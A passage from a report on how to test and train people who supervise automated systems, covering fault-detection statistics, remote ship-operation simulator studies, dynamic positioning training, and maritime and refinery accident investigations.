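An operator who catches all five seeded faults in an examination scores 100 per cent but may still miss faults fairly often. Someone who normally misses one fault in five has a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, of catching all five.

The same reasoning gives a lower bound for the true detection rate. If an operator catches each fault with probability *p*, and the faults are independent, the chance of catching all *n* is *pⁿ*. The bound is the value of *p* at which a perfect score would happen only one time in 20:

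*pⁿ* = 0.05, so *p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

If the true rate were lower, a perfect score would be even less likely. Statisticians call this threshold the one-sided 95 per cent lower bound.

| Seeded faults, all caught | Lower bound on the detection rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

A test of five faults can therefore rule out only a very poor operator. Demonstrating a 90 per cent success rate takes 29 faults if the operator misses none, or 46 if the operator misses one. For a 95 per cent rate, the numbers are 59 and 93 respectively. If each fault needs an hour, including some quiet running and a debriefing, 59 faults would take each operator about a week and a half of full-time simulator work.

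A short test can also be unfair to good operators. If an employer requires a perfect score on five faults, an operator who catches 90 per cent of faults has a 41 per cent chance of failing. One who catches only 80 per cent still has about a one in three chance of passing.

The faults also have to be independent and representative, which is difficult to arrange. An operator who is tired on the day of the test may miss several for the same reason. Testing an operator on 59 creeping valves would show almost nothing about whether they can reject a wrong diagnosis, given how narrowly the AutoCAMS students learned. To show a 90 per cent detection rate for each of four kinds of failure, an operator would need to catch 29 of each, or 116 in all.

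Plants can reduce the burden of testing by measuring the group's average performance instead of each operator's. If 30 operators face two faults each and catch all 60, the result is fairly strong evidence about that average, provided that one operator's results don't depend on another's. This is enough to judge a training course, but two caught faults are very weak evidence about any one operator. The plant should also include exercises in which nothing fails, so that it can count false alarms.

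### Why test results flatter the operator

Testing operators on more simulated faults makes the estimate of their detection rate more precise, but it doesn't correct for their expecting a fault. Operators taking a simulator exam know that something will fail within the hour, so they check readings they would not check on an ordinary shift and treat small oddities as suspicious. An operator who catches 59 faults out of 59 has shown a high detection rate only under exam conditions.

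Visual search experiments also suggest that operators miss a larger share of faults at the plant than in a simulator. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and faults are far rarer at the plant.

Trainees will still know they are in a simulator, but instructors can reduce the difference by running long sessions, often without any faults, and by giving trainees other work to do. They can also insert the fault during an exercise that seems to be about something else, such as a planned change in production.

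### Unannounced faults during normal work

Airport security tests baggage screeners while they work. Many baggage X-ray machines run software called threat image projection, which occasionally adds an image of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report the threat, a message appears saying that the image was artificial. A message also appears if the screener misses it.

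This gives screeners regular practice, immediate feedback and a reason to keep looking. It also produces far more data than any examination. If a control-room supervisor met one inserted fault a week and worked 44 weeks a year, the employer would have 59 results in about 16 months, compared with one real cooling failure in 25 years.

The inserted faults make threats seem more common than they are, which may raise the measured rate. This matters less than in an examination, because the insertions continue as part of the working conditions. If the employer stopped them, the measured rate would no longer apply.

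It is unusually easy to test operators with false signals on a baggage scanner. The worst immediate result of a fake bomb is a short delay, because the machine can immediately display a message that it was fake. A plant operator who sees a false temperature might shut down the reactor, which is expensive and can itself be dangerous. A false reading could also hide a real fault on the same instrument. And operators who know about the tests might assume that a genuine anomaly is artificial and wait for a message confirming it.

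Planting errors in an AI aid's advice is a more promising way to start testing operators than falsifying the plant's own instruments. The software could occasionally recommend a faster feed when there is hardly any cooling left, while all the readings remain true. If the operator accepted, the software would block the action and explain that it was a test. It would have to withdraw the test automatically as soon as any real alarm sounded. In a remote operations centre, the employer could mix recorded video showing a known fault into a supervisor's workload, as long as someone else was watching the ships.

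Planted errors could still reduce operators' trust in the aid, as Bainbridge feared for live automation, and an operator who catches one every day may start to reject good advice too. The employer could begin by inserting errors rarely for one group and not at all for another. Giving both groups the same unannounced simulator test at the end would show which group catches more wrong recommendations and which rejects more correct ones.

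## Experiments on people who supervise ships from shore

Researchers have begun to use simulators to test how well people supervise ships from a remote operations centre. Most of these experiments are small and Norwegian, and they vary the number of ships, the displays and the time available far more often than the training. They are still relevant to two assumptions behind the rules for remote operators, that experience at sea transfers to supervising ships from shore and that a short conversion course is enough to teach the remaining skills.

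### Gamers and navigators at the same controls

Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested 32 people at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. According to Veitch's open dataset from the experiment (2023), they were expert navigators and video game players, and they supervised simulated autonomous ferries. The experiment varied five things at once:

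| What varied | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Navigator or gamer | Neither group excelled |
| Quiet monitoring beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | Affected boredom, with minor effects on performance |
| Ferries to watch | One or three | Worse with three |
| Time available to act | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse with 20 |
| Decision support system | Available or not | Worse without it |

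Each participant dealt with two incidents. In the first, the automation detected a critical event and handed over control, so the participant only had to work out what was happening and act. In the second, the participant had to detect the event and take control unprompted. The second incident is the better test of a supervisor because it includes noticing the problem. But the order was the same for everyone, so participants had just seen something go wrong and were probably more alert than an operator three hours into an uneventful night.

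The monitoring periods were also short. Bainbridge put the limit of human vigilance at about half an hour, and even the longer period ended at about that point.

Five factors with two conditions each make 32 combinations, one for each participant, so each row of the table compares about 16 people with 16 others. A comparison of that size has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is about one standard deviation or larger. The experiment could therefore have missed a moderate difference between navigators and gamers in either direction.

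A preprint of the study, *Human Factor Influences on Supervisory Control of Remotely Operated and Autonomous Vessels* by Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2023), reported an advantage for gamers that depended on the number of ferries and the decision support. The published article reports that no group did better overall. Results that depend on a combination of factors come from even smaller groups, so neither version is a good reason to prefer gamers.

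### What the tie says about sea experience

Veitch and colleagues conclude that both groups brought transferable skills. That is plausible, but the task may also have been simple enough for anyone to learn in a few minutes. Gamers are used to watching several things on a screen and reacting fast, so they are not typical of people who have never been to sea. A third group, with experience of neither ships nor games, would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

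The incidents also tested only part of what a seafarer knows. Someone with 20 seconds to avoid a collision has no time to consider the evening's weather or whether the cargo might shift. A gamer who handles a ferry incident as well as a navigator may still be unable to plan a coastal voyage or deal with a fire on board. The result is evidence against the idea that years at sea make people much better at short interventions from a screen, but it is of little help in deciding whether remote operators should hold a seafarer's certificate for the rest of the job.

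*Cognitive Workload when Novices and Experts Supervise Autonomous Ships* (Kaarstad, Braseth and colleagues, 2023) also compared gamers and navigators, in two simulation exercises, and its results were slightly more favourable to seafarers. The gamers found some of the display designs particularly challenging. Navigators may know what to look for when a display makes it hard to find, or the designs may have suited their habits. An employer could therefore narrow the gap by improving the display, without requiring experience at sea.

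### One ship or three

The findings on the number of ships are more consistent. Veitch and colleagues found worse performance with three ferries than with one, and Kaarstad and colleagues found that participants experienced a higher workload with three ships.

An operator supervising three ships can miss a critical event entirely when there is little time to act. Suppose the operator watches each ship in turn for 20 seconds, so that each goes unwatched for 40 seconds at a time. If an event leaves 20 seconds to act, there is a one in three chance that the operator is looking at the other ships the whole time. If it leaves 60 seconds, the operator will always see the ship before time runs out, although perhaps too late to do much. An alarm or an overview chart can prompt the operator to look sooner, but only if it shows the problem.

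Passing an assessment with one ship doesn't show that a candidate can supervise three. A centre that plans to give each operator three ships should test them with three, and test them again before adding a fourth. There may also be a number of ships at which no amount of training helps, but the experiments have not established it.

### Looking at a fault without noticing it

Another simulation varied the same three factors, which were background, monitoring time and number of ferries. In it, 16 of the 32 participants failed to notice a gorilla among the passengers, although eye-tracking showed that 12 of them had looked directly at it. Participants who watched more ferries were more likely to miss it. Gamers and navigators did not differ, and neither did people who had watched for 5 or 30 minutes.

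Although the gorilla was not a navigation fault and the participants had no particular reason to look for it, people looked at something without taking it in, as in the AutoCAMS experiments. Eye-tracking records alone are therefore weak proof of competence.

Experienced people can miss engine faults in the same way. In *Advancing maritime technology* (2024), 16 marine engineers with an average of about four years at sea monitored a simulated engine room as they might from a shore centre. Each engineer did four sessions of nine and a half minutes. Each session included two faults, such as a worn cooling-water pump or a blocked air filter, and the engineers had two minutes to name the abnormal reading aloud.

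The engineers used two displays, one that showed every reading and one that showed only the most important readings and hid the rest behind a click. They detected more faults with the full display, although the researchers had expected the simpler one to help. The difference was significant for only two of the four kinds of fault (p = 0.046 and p = 0.020), and neither result would pass a stricter threshold that allows for four comparisons. A faster response to the blocked filter would pass that threshold (p = 0.003).

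All the engineers looked at the fault indicators at least once while a fault was developing, yet some did not notice that the readings had changed. The researchers suspect that clicking for details kept people's attention on one part of the screen. The engineers were expecting faults, so they would probably miss a larger share on a real watch. Several years in engine rooms did not prevent them from missing changes, but the experiment cannot measure how much their experience helped because all of them were seafarers.

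Høstmark, Strømmen and colleagues (2023), in *Proposed method for analysis of eye tracking data from unmanned ship operation*, tracked the eye movements of an even more experienced group: eight trained navigators with an average of 22 years' maritime experience. Four of them now worked in vessel traffic services, where operators monitor shipping from shore. Each participant watched a 12-minute recording of three unmanned cargo ships crossing the Oslo fjord in haze and said aloud when they would intervene.

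Five of the six people with usable eye-tracking data spent most of the time looking at the chart. During the crossing, a leisure craft came into conflict with one of the ships, and for almost two and a half minutes the craft was visible on the chart but not in the ship's camera picture. The four people whose data were usable at this point looked more and more at the video. Navigators on a bridge look out of the window when they are worried, and these four may have been doing the same. On shore, this habit could delay them when the camera shows less than the chart.

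While the conflict developed, five of the six participants looked mainly at the area around the two vessels. This is a sensible way to avoid a collision, but the operator also had two other ships to look after. Høstmark and colleagues call for more research on tunnel vision when one person controls several vessels.

### Intervening only when it is necessary

Most of these experiments measure whether people react to problems. A remote operator also has to leave the automation alone when it is right, and a simulator study of seven Norwegian-based deck officers tested both. Each officer handled eight traffic situations in a fjord, based on real ferry crossings. In each one, an autonomous navigation system announced a potential conflict and showed its planned manoeuvre on a chart. The officer then had one or two minutes to decide whether to take over before the manoeuvre began.

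Independent experts had decided beforehand which of the eight situations needed an intervention, and the published totals imply that four did. Two officers who could have worked at the same console with the same certificate responded differently. One took over in seven situations, which caught all four dangerous plans but also interrupted three sound ones. The other took over in only two and so missed at least two of the dangerous plans.

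In one complicated crossing, five of the seven officers intervened although the automation's plan was good. Two of them brought the ship dangerously close to another vessel. In interviews afterwards, those two were unaware of this and believed they had handled the situation adequately. Across the study, officers who said they understood the system's reasoning were no more accurate than those who did not. In some of the unnecessary interventions, the officers agreed with the plan and only wanted to carry it out sooner.

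The study had only seven participants, and the automation was wrong in half the situations, far more often than anyone would accept at sea. The study also always alerted the officers to the conflict, so it tested their judgement more than their ability to notice a conflict. It is still a useful model for an examination, because a candidate cannot do well just by taking over every time.

### Whether a short course is enough

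None of these experiments compared a short conversion course with a long one. Neither the UK pilot scheme's 40-hour minimum nor the 15 weeks of teaching proposed for EMSA has been tested by counting the faults that graduates catch.

The simulator results suggest that people learn the basic controls quickly. The engineers had ten minutes to get used to their displays before the test, and many of their detections were correct. The deck officers had used simulators before but had not worked with an autonomous navigation system, and they coped well in simple traffic. They did much worse in complicated traffic, where they had to judge both the situation and the system's plan. If a course is too short, trainees will probably struggle most with these judgements, so the limited hours would be better spent on them than on the basic controls.

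Research that directly examines training has used a simulated ship's bridge. *Investigating the Impact of Seafarer Training in the Autonomous Shipping Era* (2025), from Newcastle University, studied how training packages and rank affected the way seafarers recognised and diagnosed the failure of a sophisticated autopilot. Sixty seafarers took part, keeping a navigational watch in a full bridge simulator. Chan's doctoral thesis from the same university, *Transition towards autonomous shipping* (2024), also includes simulator studies with 50 and 60 participants.

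Chan reports that seafarers had difficulty recognising and diagnosing automation faults. He concludes that current education leaves them with too little situational awareness when they use highly sophisticated navigation systems, and recommends adding behavioural training to officers' courses. This is a problem for a conversion course that assumes its students already know how to supervise automation and need to learn only what is different ashore. The course may have to teach fault recognition and diagnosis from scratch.

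### Measured performance and expert opinion

Much of the writing on remote operators' skills is based on interviews, task analysis and the judgement of experienced mariners. The EMSA competence tables came from such methods, and Jung and colleagues acknowledge that too little may be known about future demands to write final guidelines.

Man and Persson set out to identify the human challenges of running electric ferries from a remote centre. *Bridge simulator as a training platform for future remotely controlled MASS navigators* considers how an existing bridge simulator could be used for remote control, and leaves the training requirements for further investigation.

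Experts are well placed to list the tasks that an operator will face. For example, a mariner knows that someone has to call the coastguard, which a simulator experiment about avoiding collisions might leave out. Experts' estimates of performance deserve less confidence. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025) draws on experienced masters' opinions of how long it takes to assume control of a ship and whether that time depends on sea experience, traffic or fatigue. Researchers could use their answers to design simulator scenarios, then time people with different amounts of experience. Measuring performance matters because people can misjudge their own, as the deck officers who were unaware of their close encounters did.

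An experiment that tests only skill would also miss some expert concerns. *Will captains hesitate to intervene in autonomous ferry operations?* (Aarset, 2026) reports that two researchers in Trondheim have asked whether penalties for taking control could influence safety decisions. An operator may recognise a dangerous manoeuvre and still wait too long because every intervention counts against the centre. A skill test would reveal this only if it included the penalty.

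### Dynamic positioning operators

The offshore industry has decades of experience with a similar job. Dynamic positioning (DP) is a computer system that holds a vessel over a fixed point by controlling its propellers and thrusters. Drilling ships and vessels that support divers depend on it. The computer estimates the vessel's position from sources such as satellite receivers and acoustic beacons on the seabed, allows for wind and current, and calculates how hard each thruster should push. A DP operator watches the console and takes over if the vessel starts to move.

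DP operators work on board, so unlike remote operators they can feel a vibration or see the platform getting closer. Otherwise the jobs have a lot in common. Both involve long, quiet watches, a computer-assembled picture of the situation, and sometimes very little time to act.

A vessel can lose position in two main ways. In a *drift-off*, it loses thrust and the wind and current carry it away. In a *drive-off*, its own thrusters push it off position, for example because the computer is using a false position. The false position can be hard to spot. If two satellite receivers share an error and their readings differ from those of one correct acoustic beacon, the computer may reject the beacon. The console can then show the vessel on its mark while the vessel is moving towards the platform.

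Suppose the vessel starts 30 metres from the platform and its thrusters accelerate it towards it at 0.03 metres per second squared. If they can slow it down at the same rate, the operator has √(30 ÷ 0.03), or about 32, seconds to notice the problem, diagnose it and reverse the thrust. An operator who spends 20 seconds deciding which position to believe has about 12 left for noticing and acting.

The best-known training scheme is that of the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners. Its standard route has five stages:

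1. An induction course on how DP works.
2. At least 60 days of DP experience at sea.
3. A simulator course that includes equipment failures and emergencies.
4. At least 60 more days of DP experience.
5. A statement from the master that the candidate is suitable to keep a DP watch.

Candidates also need a suitable seafaring qualification and must renew the DP certificate every five years. The International Marine Contractors Association (IMCA), a trade body, publishes further guidance on training and experience.

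The order of the stages is sensible because trainees know the equipment before they practise with failures, then return to real work while the practice is fresh. The UK pilot for remote operators also combines courses with supervised watches, but over a much shorter period. However, trainees spend most of their DP experience with a system that usually works, and the scheme does not by itself measure how many silent faults a certified operator would catch.

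IMCA collects incident reports from vessel operators and groups them by cause, including human error and failures of position references, thrusters, power and computers. The reports are useful for choosing faults to practise, but much less useful for measuring how well operators detect faults. An operator who rejects a bad satellite signal early may prevent anything worth reporting, so the reports contain too few successes to calculate what share of faults operators catch.

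The cause categories can mislead too. An incident that began with a failed thruster may be listed under equipment even if the operator took a minute too long to notice. One listed under human error may have begun when somebody pressed the wrong button, with no fault to detect. Researchers can interview operators about what they noticed first, but operators who know how an incident ended may remember the early signs as clearer than they were. Decades of DP experience have produced a well-developed way to train supervisors, but little proof of how much each part of the training improves their ability to catch faults.

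### A trial of training for remote operators

None of the experiments described here randomly assigned remote operators to different training and then measured how many faults they detected. Such a trial would be fairly simple to design. Half the operators would take an ordinary conversion course, and the other half would take a course of the same length in which some exercises contained deliberately planted faults and operators received feedback on those they had missed.

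Six months later, everyone would supervise three simulated ships on four separate days, without knowing when anything would fail. Each day would include one fault, such as a frozen camera picture, a drifting satellite position, a slowly changing engine reading or a dangerous turn proposed by the navigation system. The system would also make many sound proposals, and long periods would pass without faults, so that the assessors could count unnecessary interventions. Operators would get no feedback until the last day, and the assessors would not know which course anyone had taken.

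Detecting a fall in the share of faults missed from 40 to 20 per cent takes about 80 operators in each group if each operator faces one fault. Giving each operator four faults reduces the number of operators needed, but not to a quarter, because an operator who misses one fault is more likely to miss another. If two results from the same operator have a correlation of 0.2, the required number of faults rises by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.2, or 1.6. Each group would then need 128 faults, or 32 operators facing four faults each.

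The 64 participants could include equal numbers of people with and without sea experience, with each group split evenly between the two courses. This would also show how the two groups compare after the same training, although differences in age or motivation could explain part of any gap. With 16 people in each combination of background and course, the trial would be too small to tell whether seafarers benefit more from the new course than others do.

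Finding 64 working remote operators could be difficult while so few remote operation centres exist. Dynamic positioning (DP) training centres already have simulators and a regular supply of trainees, so they could run a version of the trial first, using false position signals instead of frozen cameras.

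## Accidents in which trained crews missed the fault

Outside simulator trials, evidence about how crews handle faults comes mainly from official accident investigations, which reconstruct what a crew saw and did, and often what they had been taught. Four accidents at sea and one at an oil refinery show different ways training can fail to prepare a supervisor to catch a fault. All five involved conventional automation, so they are relevant to AI only where the supervisor's task is similar.

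### The tanker Ovit

On 18 September 2013, the chemical tanker Ovit ran aground on the Varne Bank, a well-marked shoal in the Dover Strait, because the ship's planned route crossed the shoal. Nobody was hurt. The ship carried no paper charts. Its officers used an electronic chart display and information system (ECDIS), which shows the ship's position on a digital chart and should sound an alarm before the ship enters shallow water.

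According to the UK Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB)'s *Report on the investigation of the grounding of Ovit* (2014), the third officer planned the route and looked for dangers by zooming in on each leg. He was on his first contract since qualifying, and neither the master nor the second officer checked his work. The route-checking page on the ship's electronic chart system (ECDIS) listed a risk of grounding on the Varne Bank.

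The chief officer took over the watch at 02:30 and did not look at the route ahead. He chose a display scale so small that important details disappeared, and ignored the bars that the system drew across the screen to warn him of this. A cadet on lookout saw flashing lights ahead but did not report them. In a later reconstruction, the buoys marking the bank were visible from five nautical miles away, about 25 minutes before the grounding. When the ship stopped at 04:34, the chief officer thought the engines had failed, and he took 19 minutes to realise that it was aground.

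Most of the system's safeguards were useless because of how someone had set them:

| Safeguard | Setting on the Ovit | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Safety contour, the depth line between safe and unsafe water | 30 metres, the factory default | The ship crossed the line routinely, so crossing it was no warning |
| Permitted distance from the route | Zero | The alarm for leaving the route was worthless |
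| Display of dangers ahead | "Never" | Almost certainly disabled the alarm for crossing the safety contour |
| Alarm sound | Not configured | No alarm made a noise |
| Automatic loading of the best chart | Off | The officers used a 1:350,000 chart although they had one at 1:45,000 |

The company's manual defined the safety contour as 1.5 times the sum of the ship's draught and its squat, which is how much deeper a moving ship sits in shallow water: 1.5 × (7.9 + 1.0) = 13.35 metres. With that setting, the system would have used the next deeper line on the chart, at 20 metres, and shown much more clearly where the water was safe.

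### Certificates that covered the missing skills

All the Ovit's deck officers had taken a general ECDIS course and a second course, from a manufacturer-authorised trainer, on the model they used. The STCW standard for watch officers includes alarm settings that prevent grounding and the dangers of relying too much on the system, so the officers' certificates covered the skills they lacked.

MAIB concluded that the training had been ineffective, insufficient or both. It did not establish whether the officers had forgotten these things or never learned them. The master's account suggests that he never learned them. He took the course with junior officers and was too embarrassed to ask questions. He had also completed a bridge resource management course six months before the accident, but his lookout still kept quiet about the lights.

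Ten days before the grounding, an oil-industry inspector noted that the officers held ECDIS certificates and that the passage plan was well prepared, but missed the silent alarm. After the accident, MAIB showed the deck officers the page for checking routes. They took the words "no alarms" at the bottom to mean that the route was safe, although the words referred only to the data reaching the system. By asking about one screen, MAIB found a gap in the officers' knowledge that neither their courses nor the inspection had exposed.

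MAIB recommended that industry bodies write questions for inspectors to ask on ships with ECDIS, and that the manufacturer make the safety contour more prominent and its alarm reliable. It also recommended that the ship's manager, Ayder Tankers, use audits and assessments to monitor whether its ECDIS training worked. By the time of the report, the company had moved its training on specific ECDIS models to computer-based courses. The change may have spared masters the embarrassment of asking questions in class, but it was not enough to show that officers could use the system.

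### The alarm at Dover Coastguard

The Ovit also had a supervisor on shore. Dover Coastguard watches ships in the strait on radar, and at 04:11 an alarm warned its operator that the tanker was approaching the bank. The operator could select "acknowledge", which muted the alarm until the ship came closer, or "authorise", which cancelled it permanently. Authorising was meant for ships that could cross the bank safely. The operator, who was talking to another ship by radio, selected "authorise" and went back to the conversation.

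A trainee was working unsupervised because the watch manager and another qualified officer were both on a meal break. Staff shortages were chronic. Operators had no specific training in this alarm, and a manager had sent out the procedure only by email.

Of the cases here, this is the closest to the work of a remote operations centre. The alarm worked, but the operator chose the wrong response. The coastguard later added the procedure to its written instructions and training. It also allowed only watch managers and senior watch managers to authorise a ship's approach to the bank, so that a distracted trainee should no longer be able to cancel the alarm permanently.

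### The cruise ship Royal Majesty

The cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston at midday on 9 June 1995. About an hour later, its satellite receiver lost its signal because an antenna cable had come loose, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. It chirped for one second and displayed the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen.

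The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot, made by another company, did not recognise the mark. It kept steering by the estimated position while wind and current pushed the ship west. When the ship grounded near Nantucket Island the next evening, it was 17 nautical miles off its route. It had drifted an average of half a mile an hour over about 33 hours.

An alarm was supposed to sound if the receiver's position differed by more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own estimate. Let *x*₀ be the last good position, *v* the ship's measured velocity and *d* the drift that the estimate left out. After *t* hours:

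- the receiver calculated *x*₀ + *vt*;
- the autopilot also calculated *x*₀ + *vt*, from the same instruments;
- the ship was actually at *x*₀ + (*v* + *d*)*t*.

The alarm compared the first two, so it could stay silent however large the real error, *dt*, became.

The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they copied it from the same receiver. They had a second receiver, Loran-C, which used radio stations on land and showed the correct position at the time of the grounding. The NTSB concluded that nobody deliberately compared the two receivers.

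The crew had other warnings on the last evening. The chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the first buoy of the Boston traffic lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from checking it by eye, and it was probably a different buoy that marked a wreck. The second officer never saw the next buoy but told the master that he had, because the satellite receiver showed the ship on its route. He took no action when lookouts reported yellow and red lights and, later, blue and white water straight ahead. The depth alarm was still on its harbour setting of zero. At its usual setting of three metres, it might have alerted him as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

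### What the Royal Majesty's officers had learned

None of the ship's officers had previously served on a vessel with an integrated bridge, where the navigation equipment is connected and controlled from central workstations. The master had read the manuals and spent a month with his predecessor. The second officer had three weeks of training on the job, which also covered fire drills, maintenance and other duties. The training had no set curriculum, checklist or exam. The manufacturer sold classroom and simulator courses, but the cruise line had not bought any and no international rule required them.

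All the watch officers knew what "SOL" and "DR" meant and had seen them before, so another lesson on the symbols would probably have achieved little. A better course could have explained why the position alarm could not detect this failure, which the NTSB thought the officers probably did not know. It could also have had them practise comparing the two receivers when nothing seemed wrong.

The officers' experience may have made them less likely to check the ship's position against a second source. The chief officer had spent 30 of the previous 36 months on this bridge, and the NTSB suggested that years of accurate satellite positions had made such checks seem unnecessary.

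The NTSB found that the probable cause included the cruise line's failure to train its officers adequately, the officers' overreliance on automation, poor design and operating procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on the warnings. It recommended that the company have officers use more than one source of position, report missed buoys to the master and undergo periodic performance reviews. In a letter to one of the organisations concerned, the NTSB (1997) criticised an autopilot that could not compare the ship's two receivers. An AI navigation system could fail in the same way if it accepted a false position from another maker's equipment, and its supervisor would need an independent source of position to detect the error.

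### Two warships with control in the wrong place

The officers of the Ovit and the Royal Majesty did not notice that anything was wrong, while the crews of two warships noticed a problem but misunderstood its cause.

On 21 August 2017, the crew of the US destroyer John S. McCain believed they had lost steering while overtaking a tanker in the busy Singapore Strait. Ten sailors died in the collision that followed, according to NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (2019). The crew had been moving engine control from one bridge station to another. ISHN's *Collision that killed ten sailors was due to insufficient training* explains that the steering was in a backup mode that allowed one station to take control from another by accident.

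The sailor at the engine controls then slowed only the port side, which made the ship turn faster to port, towards the tanker. Nobody on the bridge was checking how that sailor carried out orders, so the team did not recognise the mismatch, according to NTSB findings reproduced by PassageMaker. The ships collided within three minutes of the sudden turn.

Several sailors on watch had come from another warship with significantly different steering controls, according to a separate investigation quoted in Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*. The investigators thought inadequate training and familiarisation might have contributed to the collision. The NTSB blamed the US Navy's ineffective oversight, which it said had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. Professional Mariner reports that the crew also failed to follow their emergency procedure for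 lost steering. The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* makes recommendations on transferring steering and engine control between stations, and on rest standards for crews.

The New Zealand survey ship HMNZS Manawanui was lost after a similar mistake. On 5 October 2024, it was surveying a reef off Samoa when the crew tried to turn from a north-northwesterly course towards the east, but the ship did not respond as they intended (DCN, *Human error caused Manawanui loss*, 2024). The crew did not realise the autopilot was still on (New Zealand Defence Force, *Details from interim court of inquiry report into HMNZS Manawanui incident released*, 2024) and thought something else had gone wrong. Events unfolded over 12 minutes (gCaptain, *Autopilot Oversight*). The ship ran aground and then sank the next day, but all 75 people on board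 survived.

According to the New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking in Samoa* (2025), the court found deficiencies in the training and qualifications of key people on the ship. It identified 12 contributing factors, including haste, distraction, weak supervision and missing procedures. The subjects of its nine recommendations included training and experience, risk management and procedures. The head of the navy said the navy's ships had little in common, so sailors had to learn new procedures each time they changed ship.

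Simulator exercises could target this mistake. The instructor would make the ship stop responding to the helm, sometimes because the steering had failed and sometimes because the autopilot or another station had control. The crew would have to identify the cause before trying a remedy. Remote operators need the same practice, since their ship's automation, its crew or another console may have control.

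### The Texas City refinery

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a distillation tower about 52 metres tall. They pumped liquid into it for more than three hours without letting any out. The tower overfilled, and flammable liquid shot out of a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) published its final report in 2007.

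The level instrument covered only the bottom three metres or so of the tower. Once the liquid rose above that, the reading was meaningless. It showed the level at about 2.4 metres and slowly falling, while the true level was approaching 48 metres. One high-level alarm had gone off hours earlier, when the previous shift was filling the tower, and a separate high-level alarm never sounded.

The operator at the control panel could still have worked out that the reading was wrong. Liquid was flowing steadily into the tower and none was flowing out, so the level could not have been falling. But the control system showed the two flows on different screens and did not calculate the difference between them.

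The CSB found the training programme inadequate. The refinery had cut its central training staff from 28 people to eight, and operators had no simulator for practising start-ups and other rare, dangerous situations. Such practice might have taught them to compare the flows whenever a level reading looked odd. But it would not have repaired the instruments or given more rest to the panel operator, who was running three process units alone and had worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row. The CSB also blamed cost-cutting and production pressure from higher up in the company.

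To address these causes, the CSB recommended that instructors who knew the process train operators face to face and assess their competence, and that operators practise abnormal situations on simulators or similar tools. It also recommended that the refinery put an extra operator at the panel during start-ups and display the balance of flows into and out of its towers. It asked industry and union bodies to develop guidelines on fatigue.

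### Whether anyone tested the recommended training

The longest record of using training as a remedy comes from electronic charts. In 2008, the cargo ship CFL Performer ran onto Haisborough Sand, off eastern England, after its chief officer changed the route on the electronic chart system (ECDIS). None of the ship's officers had been trained to use it. The UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) recommended that the UK support a proposal to add ECDIS skills to STCW, the international convention on seafarers' training, which now includes them.

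The officers of the Ovit, which grounded five years later, had taken two courses. In December 2016, the bulk carrier Muros also ran onto Haisborough Sand after the officer of the watch revised its route on the ECDIS, according to MAIB's *Grounding of bulk carrier Muros* (2017). MAIB's *Grounding of general cargo vessel Kaami* (2021) recommends better guidance on using ECDIS effectively. It also reports that MAIB was working with its Danish counterpart on a study of how officers use these systems, to support better design and training.

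Such accidents continued after the courses became compulsory, but the courses may still have made them rarer. International rules made ECDIS compulsory for more and more ships between 2012 and 2018, so the number of groundings involving it could have risen even if each officer had become more careful. A fair evaluation would need to compare accident rates among ships with similar equipment and routes but differently trained crews.

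Investigators usually follow up their recommendations to check whether the recipients acted. Two months after the Royal Majesty grounded, the NTSB urged manufacturers and shipping bodies to warn ship operators and get them to check their integrated bridges for similar weaknesses. It later closed all five recommendations because the recipients had taken acceptable action. Those closures do not show how many faults crews have caught since. MAIB came closer to asking for an evaluation in its recommendation to Ayder Tankers, but it left the company to judge its own training and did not specify that anyone should count missed faults.

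### How accident reports can mislead

Accident investigations, like the incident reports on dynamic positioning, rarely cover crews who caught the fault in time. The Ovit had passed through the Dover Strait three times in the previous three months without grounding, but nobody studied those passages in the same detail.

Looking only at accidents can make good training seem useless. Suppose 1,000 crews face the same fault, and 900 of them have had training that cuts the share of crews missing it from 20 to 5 per cent. Then 45 trained crews and 20 untrained ones will miss it. Trained crews will account for 69 per cent of the accidents, even though the training prevents three-quarters of the misses they would otherwise have made.

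Hindsight makes the case for more training look stronger than it is. An investigator who knows that the Royal Majesty was off course can easily see what the red lights meant. The second officer had to interpret them while a display that had been right for years showed the ship in the traffic lanes. Investigators can also say after almost any missed fault that a better-trained person would have caught it. This is often true, but it applies to so many accidents that it gives little help in choosing between training and another remedy.

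Witnesses can be unreliable too. The Royal Majesty's chief officer testified that he had compared the two position receivers at 5 pm and 6 pm and found them about a mile apart. At the average rate of drift, the ship should have been roughly 14 miles off its route by then. He may have misremembered, misread the display or tried to protect himself. Investigators who must rely on what officers say they checked may wrongly conclude that the officers looked but did not understand what they saw.

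### Training or design as the remedy

In every one of these accidents, a known feature of the equipment or organisation made the error easier to make, which is the argument for prioritising design over training.

| Accident | Training beforehand | Problem that training could not remove |
|---|---|---|
| Ovit | Two ECDIS courses | Safety alarms that users could disable; too few qualified people on watch ashore |
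| Royal Majesty | On-the-job training without an exam | An autopilot that ignored invalid data; an alarm that could not detect the error |
| John S. McCain | Some sailors trained on different controls | A steering mode that allowed unintended transfers of control |
| Manawanui | Gaps in training and qualifications | Procedures that differed between ships |
| Texas City | A reduced programme without a simulator | A misleading level reading; one tired operator for three units |

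After the Ovit grounded, MAIB's chief inspector wrote that training and company culture "can only go so far" while users can operate a system with its key safety features disabled. More than 30 companies were making ECDIS equipment, each with its own way of operating it, so an officer who changed ships might have to learn a different set of menus.

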